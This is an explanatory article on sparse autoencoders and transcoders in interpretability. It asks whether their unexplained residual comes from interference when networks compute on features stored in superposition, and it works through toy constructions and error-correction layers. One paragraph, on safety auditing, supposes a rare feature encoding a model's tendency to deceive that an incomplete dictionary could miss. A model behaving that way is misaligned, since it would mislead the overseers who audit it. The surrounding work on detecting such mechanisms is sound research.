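# Superposition interference as a source of unexplained error in sparse autoencoders and transcoders

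## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are standard tools in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained neural networks in terms of parts a person can understand. They approximate the numbers inside a network, called activations, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, but the sum never matches exactly. Superposition interference is one proposed explanation for part of this error. A network that computes with many overlapping features may add small unwanted terms to its own activations, and lengthening the list would not necessarily account for them.

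### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe each layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

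The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then processes each token separately through simple nonlinear units called neurons. Both sublayers only add to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. The term is unrelated to the "residual" of a dictionary, which is defined later. An activation is the vector for one token at one chosen place in the network, either in the residual stream or inside a sublayer.

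A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give each feature one direction in the space of activations. With $d$ features of values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the activation is then

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

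The features can be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activation is assumed to be linear. This linearity is a hypothesis with some support. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when the number of features $d$ exceeds $m$, some of their directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum overlap, known as the Welch bound. For unit-length directions, at least one pair must have an inner product of size $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$ or more. When $d$ is far larger than $m$, this is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.02 for a space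 of 2,000 dimensions. Actual arrangements overlap more than this minimum. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, puts its own measure of pairwise overlap at about 0.15 for a billion features in roughly 2,000 dimensions, close to the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. A wide network therefore probably has a great many small overlaps.

Three features can be represented in a plane by unit directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$. According to Elhage and colleagues, this equilateral triangle is the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features, and it meets the Welch floor exactly. If only feature 1 is active, with value $t > 0$, the activation is $t w_1$, and its inner products with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The two negative readings are interference, since features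 2 and 3 are absent. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both, so the three features can be read out exactly from two dimensions as long as only one is active at a time.

More than one feature can be active at once. If features 1 and 2 both have the value $t$, the activation is $t(w_1 + w_2)$, which equals $-t w_3$. The readings are then $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$, so after the ReLU both active features come out at half their true value. If all three features have the value $t$, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

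Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active together. Suppose each of three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. About 3 percent of inputs then have some active feature, and only about one in a hundred of those has two or more. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Treating features as independent is a simplification. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference acts like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but that correlated features can be arranged so that their overlap reinforces the right answer.

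### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a toy network the experimenter knows the directions $w_i$. In a language model nobody does, and the sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn them from a large sample of activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its general form as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

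The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of directions is the dictionary, and a direction together with its number in $z$ is a latent. Calling it a latent rather than a feature leaves open whether it matches anything the network uses.

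Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$, where $S$ is a penalty that discourages active latents. Designs differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of latents above their thresholds. Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Many of the autoencoders that Engels and colleagues study have an L0 near 60 and dictionaries of at least 16,000 latents. Shi and colleagues cite a much larger dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, about 12 million of them live. Researchers choose the dictionary size, so it does not measure how many features the network has.

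A transcoder has nearly the same structure but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder's training loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus a multiple of the summed sizes of the latents. Dunefsky and colleagues favor transcoders because they describe a computation, while autoencoders describe only a state. The inner product between one latent's output direction and a later latent's input direction gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which is the same for every input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer for the Qwen-3 models. It distinguishes these from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents also contribute to the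 outputs of later MLP sublayers.

### The residual and its possible sources

The residual is whatever the dictionary misses: $x - \hat{x}$ for an autoencoder, $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ for a transcoder. Its usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and for a transcoder the sublayer's output replaces $x$. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting the mean. Shi and colleagues report that the three dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35. An FVU means little without its L0, because a dictionary that can use more latents per token can usually explain more of the variance.

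FVU also doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in MLP sublayers of Gemma 3 4B and followed them with a trained linear map. The altered model's predictions were closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the sublayers, even though the sparsified MLPs had substantially higher FVU. A large residual can therefore do little harm to the model's predictions, and presumably a small one can do a lot.

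What does the residual consist of? Engels and colleagues start from a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense component, meaning a part that is not a sum of a few fixed directions. Suppose the dictionary has learned the first $K$ features, imperfectly, with estimated values $\hat{f}_i$ and directions $\hat{w}_i$. The residual then splits into three sums:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \le K} \big(f_i w_i - \hat{f}_i \hat{w}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > K} f_i w_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}}$$

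Interference from computation has no term of its own here. To the extent that no short list of directions can capture it, it falls under the dense component, next to anything else of that kind. Separating it out gives four candidate sources:

- Unlearned features are sparse linear features for which the dictionary has no latent yet, often because they are rare.
- Interference consists of unwanted terms that the network writes when it computes on several overlapping features at once.
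- Other dense or curved structure covers noise-like components, and also quantities such as the day of the week, which some models lay out around a circle.
- Introduced error is the autoencoder's own: it has the feature but gets the direction or the amount wrong.

A curved feature does not necessarily leave a lasting residual, because several directions can approximate a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) derives conditions under which a dictionary that closely reconstructs a curved set of activations also captures the set about as closely.

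Elhage and colleagues want to list every feature of a network for safety reasons. A complete list would support claims that the network contains no mechanism of a given kind, including dangerous ones that nobody thought to test for. An auditor with an incomplete dictionary cannot make such a claim. If the dictionary's unexplained gap consists of unlearned features, one of them may be what the auditor is looking for, because dictionaries tend to learn common features first and a tendency to deceive in some unusual situation would be uncommon. The remedy would then be to train a larger dictionary, though this is expensive. If the gap is interference, there may be nothing meaningful in it to find, and a larger dictionary may not shrink it by much. The fitted scaling curves level off above zero as dictionaries grow, and circuit graphs, which trace how a model reaches an answer, include the residual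 as uninterpreted error nodes, but neither fact establishes which kind of gap it is.

### Overlap in storage and interference from computation

It is tempting to argue that overlapping directions interfere, so a dictionary of overlapping directions must leave a residual. The argument fails. Take an activation that is exactly a sparse sum, $x = \sum_j z_j \phi_j$, and a dictionary that holds exactly those unit directions $\phi_j$. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) writes out what happens on projecting $x$ onto direction $i$:

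$$\phi_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)\, z_j$$

The second term is interference, which cannot be zero for every pair of directions when there are more directions than dimensions. It is an error in reading the activation, which itself contains only $\sum_j z_j \phi_j$. An encoder that accounts for the overlaps can recover the true $z_j$, and these reconstruct the activation exactly.

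In the triangle example with features 1 and 2 both at $t$, the separate readings of $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$ were all wrong, but the coefficients $t$, $t$ and 0 reconstruct the activation exactly. In the worst case, with all three features active, the activation is zero, and the dictionary reproduces it with no active latents and no residual. The feature values cannot be recovered from the activation, but the FVU does not reflect this loss.

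Lower bounds on the overlap between feature directions do not carry over to residuals. For $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, are at least $d(d-m)/m$, which is 1.5 for three directions in two dimensions. This limits how well a linear readout using those same directions can recover the feature values. Shi and colleagues point out that it implies nothing about the error in reconstructing the activation, and in particular does not explain the level at which the scaling curves flatten. Exact recovery is possible even with heavy overlap. They review a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which shows that for suitable directions an optimisation procedure recovers any $k$ active features exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(d/k)$.

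Overlap does make encoding harder, and a standard encoder is crude, with one linear map and one pass through $\sigma$. If the triangle's ReLU readout served as the encoder, it would return $t/2$ for each of the two active features. The reconstruction would be half the activation, leaving a quarter of its squared length in the residual even though the dictionary is perfect. This is introduced error, and better inference removes it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect on real dictionaries by freezing 4,096 learned directions in a 512-dimensional space and replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks directions one at a time. The length of the residual relative to the activation fell by 15 to 25 percent, which is a drop of roughly 28 to 44 percent in squared length, the measure FVU uses. These were small dictionaries of an unusual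 design, so the figure is no guide to large ones. Still, attributing a residual to a deeper cause requires ruling out a weak encoder first.

For interference to produce a residual that even ideal inference cannot remove, then, the activation must contain something besides the sparse sum. Shi and colleagues allow for this by writing

$$h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d + \xi$$

with $\xi$ standing for noise or any other structure outside the features. Storage in superposition leaves $\xi$ at zero. Computation in superposition, where a layer computes new features from overlapping ones with fewer neurons than one per computed feature, need not. Elhage and colleagues trained a small example, a network with 40 neurons that had to output the absolute values of 100 features. The direct method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With sufficiently sparse features,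 the trained network shared its neurons among several features instead.

A shared neuron can produce output that belongs to no single feature. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - \tfrac12)$ outputs $\tfrac12$ when either feature alone is at 1, but $\tfrac32$ when both are, which is $\tfrac12$ more than the sum of the separate outputs. Whenever both features are at 1, the neuron adds this extra $\tfrac12$, multiplied by its output direction, to the residual stream. If later layers use the coincidence, it is a new feature; otherwise, the extra term is interference that is part of the activation itself. The hypothesis about residuals is that in trained language models an appreciable part of $\xi$ consists of such interference terms, each small and tied to a particular combination of active features.

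## How computing on overlapping features creates interference, and how networks suppress it

A network can add interference terms to its activations only where it computes something nonlinear. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $b$. If the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, the output is

$$A(f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d) + b = f_1 (A w_1) + \dots + f_d (A w_d) + b$$

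A linear layer $A$ changes the feature directions from $w_i$ to $A w_i$ but leaves the feature values the same. A dictionary with the directions $A w_i$ and decoder bias $b$ therefore reconstructs the output exactly, with no more active latents than the input requires, however much the directions overlap. Adding the output back to the residual stream also changes only the directions, from $w_i$ to $w_i + A w_i$. After any number of linear layers, the activations would be as easy to describe as the embeddings.

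Attention is linear when its pattern is fixed. It adds up linear transformations of earlier tokens' vectors, which gives another sum of feature directions, though possibly one with many more active terms. The pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the activations. The MLP sublayer is the clearest source of new terms, and the theory below is almost entirely about MLPs.

Networks cannot avoid the nonlinearity, because linear maps compute very little. Take two Boolean features $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and their logical AND, which is 1 when both are 1. The best linear approximation, $(x_1 + x_2)/2 - \tfrac14$, gives $-\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ for zero, one and two active features, where the right answers are 0, 0 and 1. This error of $\tfrac14$ ruins the next step. Suppose a later layer needs the AND of features 1 and 2 plus the AND of features 3 and 4. The linear versions add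 up to $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/2 - \tfrac12$, which is $\tfrac12$ both when only features 1 and 2 are active and when only features 1 and 3 are, although the true values are 1 and 0.

### The interaction term

The interaction term measures how far a layer departs from treating its active features separately. Let $F$ be the layer and let $u_i = f_i w_i$ be the contribution of active feature $i$ to its input. For $k$ active features the interaction term is

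$$\big[F(u_1 + \dots + u_k) - F(0)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[F(u_i) - F(0)\big]$$

Subtracting the zero-input output $F(0)$ keeps the layer's constant from counting once per feature. For a linear layer the whole expression is zero.

Suppose feature 1 contributes 1 to the input of a single ReLU neuron without a bias, and feature 2 contributes $-0.3$. The neuron outputs 1 when only feature 1 is active, 0 when only feature 2 is active, and 0.7 when both are, so the interaction term is $0.7 - 1 - 0 = -0.3$. The negative contribution need not serve any purpose. It can come entirely from overlap, if the neuron reads the direction $w_1$ and $w_2$ happens to have an inner product of $-0.3$ with it. The ReLU removes this contribution when feature 2 is active alone, but not when feature 1 is also active, because the total input is then positive.

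For two contributions $a$ and $b$ to such a neuron, the interaction term is zero if they have the same sign and $-\min(|a|, |b|)$ if their signs differ. Interactions therefore arise when features push the neuron's input across its threshold or in opposite directions around it. A neuron that stays on the same side of its threshold for all the inputs being considered behaves linearly and adds no interaction.

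An interaction term can also be the intended result of a computation. Suppose the neuron has a bias of $-1$ and two features each contribute 1 to its input. The neuron outputs 0 when only one of them is active and 1 when both are, so the interaction term is their AND. If a third, unrelated feature contributes another 0.3 through overlap, the output rises to 1.3, and the extra 0.3 is interference. The interaction term includes both the AND and the interference.

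A layer multiplies each neuron's interaction term by that neuron's output direction and adds up the results. Different pairs of features cross different thresholds, so each pair produces its own mixture of output directions. With 20,000 features, there are about 200 million pairs, and triples add more. The size of these mixtures depends on how the network arranges its neurons, and it can be calculated for some arrangements.

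### Computing every pairwise AND

The best-studied arrangement comes from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They begin with a definition of when a network's activations make a feature available. Activations $a(x)$ represent Boolean features $f_1, \dots, f_d$ *ε-linearly* if each feature has a readout vector $r_i$ with

$$|r_i \cdot a(x) - f_i(x)| < \varepsilon$$

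for every feature and every allowed input $x$. The readout may include a constant. This is a worst-case standard, and it is stricter than linear separability, which requires only that some threshold divide the inputs with the feature from those without it. Under mere separability, readings can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold on either side, and no continuous layer can send one side close to 0 and the other close to 1.

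Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for some pairs of separable features, no MLP layer can make their AND even separable. Their example does not support this claim. It has two coordinates, and each feature is present when its coordinate is positive. The smaller coordinate is therefore positive exactly when both features are present, and three ReLU neurons can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The rest of the theory does not depend on this claim.

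The task is to compute the AND of every pair among $d$ Boolean features, at most $k$ of which are active on any input. The direct method gives each pair its own neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Almost all of these neurons output zero on any one input, and superposition uses this idle capacity.

In the shared version there are $n$ neurons, each with a bias of $-1$. Each neuron reads each feature with probability $p = (\log^2 d)/\sqrt{n}$, independently and with weight 1, so it ends up with a random subset of the features and turns on when at least two of them are active. For a neuron whose subset includes features 1 and 2, the input before the ReLU is

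$$\underbrace{-1 + x_1 + x_2}_{\text{AND of 1 and 2, after the ReLU}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{others in the subset}} x_i}_{\text{interference terms}}$$

The same neuron serves every other pair of features in its subset, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ interfere with those pairs. To read out the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all neurons that read both. The subsets of these neurons share those two features but otherwise differ at random, so a third active feature disturbs only a few of the neurons in the average.

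To see how large the errors are, suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads each of 1,000 features with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, and two features share about 25 neurons. Suppose also that features A, B and C are active and D and E are not.

- For the AND of A and B, which should be 1, each shared neuron outputs 1, or 2 if it also reads C. The average is about 1.05.
- For the AND of A and D, which should be 0, a shared neuron is silent unless it also reads B or C. The average is about 0.10.
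- For the AND of D and E, which should also be 0, a shared neuron must read at least two of the three active features to turn on. The average is about 0.007.

So 10,000 neurons can compute nearly half a million ANDs with a typical error of a tenth or less. Some pairs have larger errors. About 3,000 pairs have exactly one active member on this input, and for one or two of them, at least a third of the shared neurons will also receive input from another active feature. Interference can only raise these readouts, so the errors never cancel.

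Hänni and colleagues bound the errors for all pairs at once. The error is at most of order $k^2 \log^2 d/\sqrt{n}$ when one or both features of a pair are active, and at most of order $k^3 \log^4 d/n$ when neither is. For a fixed $k$, about $\log^8 d/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the advantage appears only when $d$ is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 d)^8$ is about 25 billion when $d$ is a million. Taken literally, the formula would then require 2.5 trillion neurons for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, more than the 500 billion that the direct method uses. The proof has loose constants, and the smaller example above does much better than the formula, but the theorem gives no practical estimate for a real layer.

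Most of the error in the example is the harmless kind that comes from storage. Each pair of features has a fixed AND direction, the vector with a 1 for every neuron that reads both features and a 0 elsewhere. A neuron that reads $j \ge 1$ active features outputs $j - 1$, while the sum of the directions of all active pairs has the value $j(j-1)/2$ at that neuron. The two values are equal when $j$ is 1 or 2 and differ when $j$ is 3 or more. The activation is therefore an exact sparse sum of these AND directions, except on neurons that read three or more active features.

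With three active features, about 72 neurons turn on, and only about one of them takes input from all three. The leftover has less than 2 percent of the activation's squared length. With 20 active features, it has about half. Those 20 features also make 190 active pairs, so the "sparse" part is no longer very sparse. A dictionary might fit the activation better with different coefficients, but the comparison shows that this kind of interference rises steeply with the number of active features.

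### When the inputs overlap too

So far we have assumed that each neuron reads its features without interference, but in a transformer the input features are themselves in superposition, so the layer has to read them along overlapping directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when $k$ features are active in $m$ dimensions and their directions are random, a single reading has interference of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. A neuron in the AND construction adds up the readings of all the features in its subset, including the inactive ones, so its input contains noise of order $\sqrt{p d k/m}$.

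In a network with 20,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, 10,000 neurons, $p = 0.05$ and three active features, each neuron reads about 1,000 features. The noise has a typical size of 0.55, more than half the difference between one and two active inputs. A neuron with exactly one active input should output nothing. Without noise, its input is $-1 + 1 = 0$, right at the ReLU's threshold, so every positive fluctuation passes through, and on average the neuron outputs about 0.4 times the typical size of the noise. Each active feature reaches about 500 neurons, most of which have no other active input. Their combined output depends on the whole combination of active features and is no longer a sum of AND directions.

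For the noise to stay small as $d$ grows, the width must grow at least like $d^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $k$. Hänni and colleagues give this figure in their abstract, but their theorem for superposed inputs gives $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, which Shi and colleagues repeat. The noise estimate supports $d^{2/3}$ for the wiring described here, and the smaller width would require connecting the neurons differently.

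Li and colleagues prove sharper results for the reading step alone. They store $d$ Boolean features in random directions and compute each AND with its own threshold unit. Their results give the number of dimensions the stored vector needs, with no limit on the number of neurons. The unit for features $i$ and $j$ takes the dot product of the stored vector with $w_i + w_j$. Without interference, the result is 0, 1 or 2, so the natural threshold is $\tfrac32$. With this threshold, the vector needs about $16\,k \log d$ dimensions for the expected number of wrong ANDs to vanish, but $8\,k \log d$ are enough for all ANDs to be right on almost every input. Better thresholds lower these to $4\,k \log d$ and $2\,k \log d$. The constants hold when $\log k$ is negligible compared with $\log d$. For a million features with 20 active ($d = 10^6$, $k = 20$), the fuller formulas give between about 3,200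 and 5,400 dimensions, which is within the range of real models.

The two criteria differ because the ANDs share readings. One unlucky reading of a feature can flip many ANDs on the same input. Rare inputs then have huge numbers of errors, which raise the average, while most inputs have none.

### Many small networks inside a large one

The same sharing works for computations more complicated than an AND. Suppose there are $T$ small networks, each with $c$ neurons per layer, and one large network with $n$ neurons per layer, where $n$ is smaller than $Tc$. The small networks must then share neurons. On any given input only $k$ of them are active, in the sense that they have something to compute. The aim is for the large network's activation at each layer to be

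$$A = E_1 a_1 + E_2 a_2 + \dots + E_T a_T + \delta$$

where $a_t$ is the activation of small network $t$, the fixed matrix $E_t$ places it among the dimensions of the large one, and $\delta$ is a remainder. Only the active networks contribute to the sum, so it is sparse. The remainder holds everything that sharing has added, and plays the part of the extra term $\xi$ in the activation model of Shi and colleagues.

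Some of $\delta$ comes from *read-in interference*. To recover $a_t$, the large network multiplies $A$ by the transpose of $E_t$, but because the placements are not perpendicular, the result also includes contributions from the other active networks. With random placements, each contribution is about $\sqrt{c/n}$ times the size of that network's activations. *Read-out interference* occurs at the neurons. A large neuron may represent neurons from several small networks, and if two of these are active at once, it receives the sum of their inputs, which is wrong for both. The large network reduces this error by representing each small neuron with several of its own and averaging them, so that a few wrong copies have little effect.

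This construction is difficult to extend to many layers. Its first version, from 2024, treated the noise at each layer as small and did not track it correctly through later layers. A 2025 correction found that the errors in that version grow out of control, because the large network's weight matrices always contain the weights of all $T$ small networks, including those that are inactive on the current input. An inactive network's weights multiply any noise that reaches it and write the result back into shared neurons. Without suppression, each layer multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{Tc/n}$, which is greater than 1 whenever neurons are shared. For 557 networks of four neurons each in a layer of 1,000, the factor is about 1.5 per layer, or more than 7 over five layers.

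The corrected construction limits noise with thresholds and with a more careful placement, in which neurons of two different small networks share at most one large neuron. It also assumes that an inactive small network outputs zero, even when its input contains a little noise.

1. At the input there is no error, because the designer can place the input vectors freely, with the first layer's weights already applied.
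2. In layer 1, active networks spill into inactive ones that share neurons with them. A network that should read zero reads about $\sqrt{kc/n}$ instead. Active networks disturb one another by a similar amount.
3. In layer 2, the false readings pass through the weights of the inactive networks. Some of the results arrive at neurons that the active networks are using and return to them as noise. Each contribution is tiny, but there are on the order of $T$ sources, and together they amount to about $(c/n)\sqrt{kT}$.
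4. In later layers the noise on the active networks accumulates, with its typical size growing like the square root of the number of layers. The noise on the inactive ones does not.

The noise that returns in layer 2 is larger than the spill of layer 1 by a factor of $\sqrt{Tc/n}$. For 557 four-neuron networks, with one network active and activations of size 1, the estimated noise is 0.09 and the estimated spill is 0.06. The larger error doesn't appear until layer 2, so a network with only one computing layer never shows it and doesn't need to suppress it.

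The noise stays below the signal for every small network on every input only if $T$ is at most about $n^2/(k^2c^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. This limit is roughly proportional to the number of weights in a layer. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so computation imposes a much tighter limit than storage.

These estimates are of typical size and assume that contributions from different small networks are uncorrelated. The calculation treats the error as noise, but a trained network has fixed weights, so the same combination of active features always produces the same error. Correlations could make the errors larger. For instance, ReLU neurons never have negative outputs, so features that a layer computes tend to have positive overlaps, and errors that pass directly into the next computation may add up where the calculation assumes they cancel.

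A hand-built network provides a rough test of the estimates at a realistic size. It has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 small networks of four neurons each, with each small neuron spread over six large ones. In each small network, two neurons maintain an on-off indicator, and the other two hold a two-dimensional vector that rotates by a fixed angle at each layer while the indicator is on. The vectors have length 1, so always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The average error stayed below 1 for the first three of five rotations, and for the first four when only one small network was active. But the errors of all 557 networks stayed below 1 for only two rotations with one network active, and for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one network did no better than guessing zero at the first rotation.

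The predictions were accurate while errors were small. Once the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which turned on further neurons, and the error grew much faster than predicted. The small networks in this test had a combined 2,228 neurons per layer, a little over twice the number available. The asymptotic limit, ignoring all constants, would have allowed tens of thousands of small networks, so independent computations are much harder to pack at this width than the limit suggests. Real models are wider, and many of their computations are probably not independent, so the test is weak evidence about how heavily they share neurons.

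### Thresholds and error-correction layers

The on-off indicator in the rotation test shows how a threshold removes noise. At each layer two neurons replace the indicator's value $\alpha$ by

$$\text{ReLU}\big(2\alpha - \tfrac12\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(2\alpha - \tfrac32\big)$$

This function is 0 for every $\alpha$ up to $\tfrac14$ and 1 for every $\alpha$ from $\tfrac34$ upward. It maps 0.2 back to 0 and 0.8 back to 1, so an error of less than a quarter disappears. A single neuron such as $\text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$ also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it turns 0.9 into 0.8 and then 0.6, doubling the error at every layer. Suppression does not require most neurons to be silent, since both neurons are on when $\alpha$ is 1 and their slopes cancel.

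The method relies on a gap between the permitted values, but the rotating vector can point in any direction. A layer therefore cannot distinguish a slightly wrong vector from a correct one that is slightly different, so the noise on the vector remains while its rotation is active. More generally, thresholds can remove noise from continuous features only when the features are inactive.

Hänni and colleagues extend rounding to a vector of superposed Boolean features. Their four-step error-correction layer takes an activation from which every feature can be read with a small error and returns a cleaner encoding of the same features.

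1. The layer takes the inner product of the activation with each feature direction. Each result is 0 or 1 plus a small error.
2. Every feature has a random code, a pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on about $\sqrt{n/k}$ of the $n$ neurons and 0 on the rest. The layer multiplies each reading by its feature's code and adds up the results, neuron by neuron. Since both of these steps are linear, a single weight matrix performs them.
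3. The input to each neuron is now a whole number, from the codes of the active features, plus the sum of the small reading errors of all the features whose codes include that neuron. The signs are random, so the errors partly cancel.
4. A staircase function, made from several ReLUs in the same way as the indicator's step, rounds each input to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2. The stairs are flat within a third of each whole number, so a total error below a third vanishes.

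The result is an exact sum of the active features' codes, except where three or more active codes share a neuron and exceed the staircase's range. Reading a feature from this sum still involves interference of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ because the codes overlap. This is storage interference, so a dictionary of those codes can reconstruct the sum with no residual. In a network made only of such layers, successful correction would restore the sparse sum.

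The guarantee is asymptotic, and networks of ordinary size leave little room for error. With 10,000 neurons and four active features, each code uses about 50 neurons and each reading has a typical error of 0.02. If there are 20,000 features, each neuron collects the errors of about 100 of them, for a total near 0.2, and about one neuron in ten goes beyond the flat part of its stair. With 50,000 features, nearly three in ten do.

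Hänni and colleagues' main result is that a network alternating AND layers with correction layers can emulate a Boolean circuit with $d$ gates per layer and at most $k$ of them active. The network has width about $d^{2/3} k^2$ and twice the circuit's depth, and it computes the right outputs on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in $d$. Without the correction layers, the error could grow exponentially with depth. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof is only a sketch with draft supporting material, and the result covers only Boolean features under a strict limit on how many are active.

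Computing in superposition need not accumulate noise, at least for Boolean features. Shi and colleagues also review a construction by Adler and Shavit (2024) in which each stage recovers its outputs exactly by thresholding and then re-encodes them, so error does not build up however many stages are chained. The basic version allows two active inputs at a time and needs a width of about $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$ to compute $d'$ ANDs. How much interference remains in a trained network therefore depends on how much of it the network corrects, which these theorems do not address.

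Whether networks learn anything similar in training is also an empirical question. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes small networks that share their neurons among all 100 features when the loss heavily penalizes large errors, but these networks have only one computing layer, so they have no accumulated noise to correct. The evidence for language models is indirect. A correcting mechanism must preserve changes along feature directions while damping other changes, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found a matching difference in sensitivity in six models. They acknowledge that other forms of learned robustness could also explain it.

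### Noise-cancelling terms in the residual stream

In most of the constructions above, each layer's output replaces the previous activation, so a layer can remove noise by not passing it on. A transformer's MLP sublayer cannot do that, because it can only add to the residual stream. The consequences below are inferences from this constraint, and none of the works above tests them.

Write the activation before the sublayer as $x = s + e$, where $s$ is the clean sparse sum and $e$ is interference from earlier layers. Suppose the sublayer computes some new features with the sum $c$ and also cleans the stream, so that $s + c$ remains. Then

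$$s + e + \text{MLP}(x) = s + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = c - e$$

The layer's output has to include $-e$, the exact negative of the noise, to cancel it, although this term represents nothing about the text.

For a Boolean feature, the correction is the rounded reading minus the actual reading. In the single-neuron example, an output that should have been 1 was 0.7, so a later layer would have to write $+0.3$ along the same direction. If an inactive feature has a reading of 0.02, the layer must write $-0.02$. A full correction must therefore adjust every feature the noise affects, most of them inactive, by amounts that depend on which combination of features produced the noise.

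A transcoder of the layer must therefore reproduce all of $c - e$, including the $-e$ term, which only removes noise. The same noise may also make up a larger share of the transcoder's target than of a residual-stream autoencoder's. Suppose that $s$, which gathers the output of many layers, has an average squared length of 10, that $c$ has 1 and that $e$ has 0.25, with all three perpendicular and averaging zero. Then $e$ makes up about 2 percent of the variance before the layer but 20 percent of the variance of the layer's output. These lengths are invented, but the same noise makes up a larger share of the variance wherever the clean signal is smaller.

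Instead of canceling its noise, a network can leave $e$ in the stream and rely on the thresholds of later neurons to filter it out. In that case no layer writes $-e$, and later autoencoders have to reconstruct activations that contain $e$ plus any noise the following layers add. A layer can also cancel only part of the noise. If it removes half of $e$, a quarter of the original squared length remains in the stream and another quarter appears in the layer's output. How trained transformers divide the noise between the stream and layer outputs is unknown, so a small interference term in one does not rule out a large one in the other.

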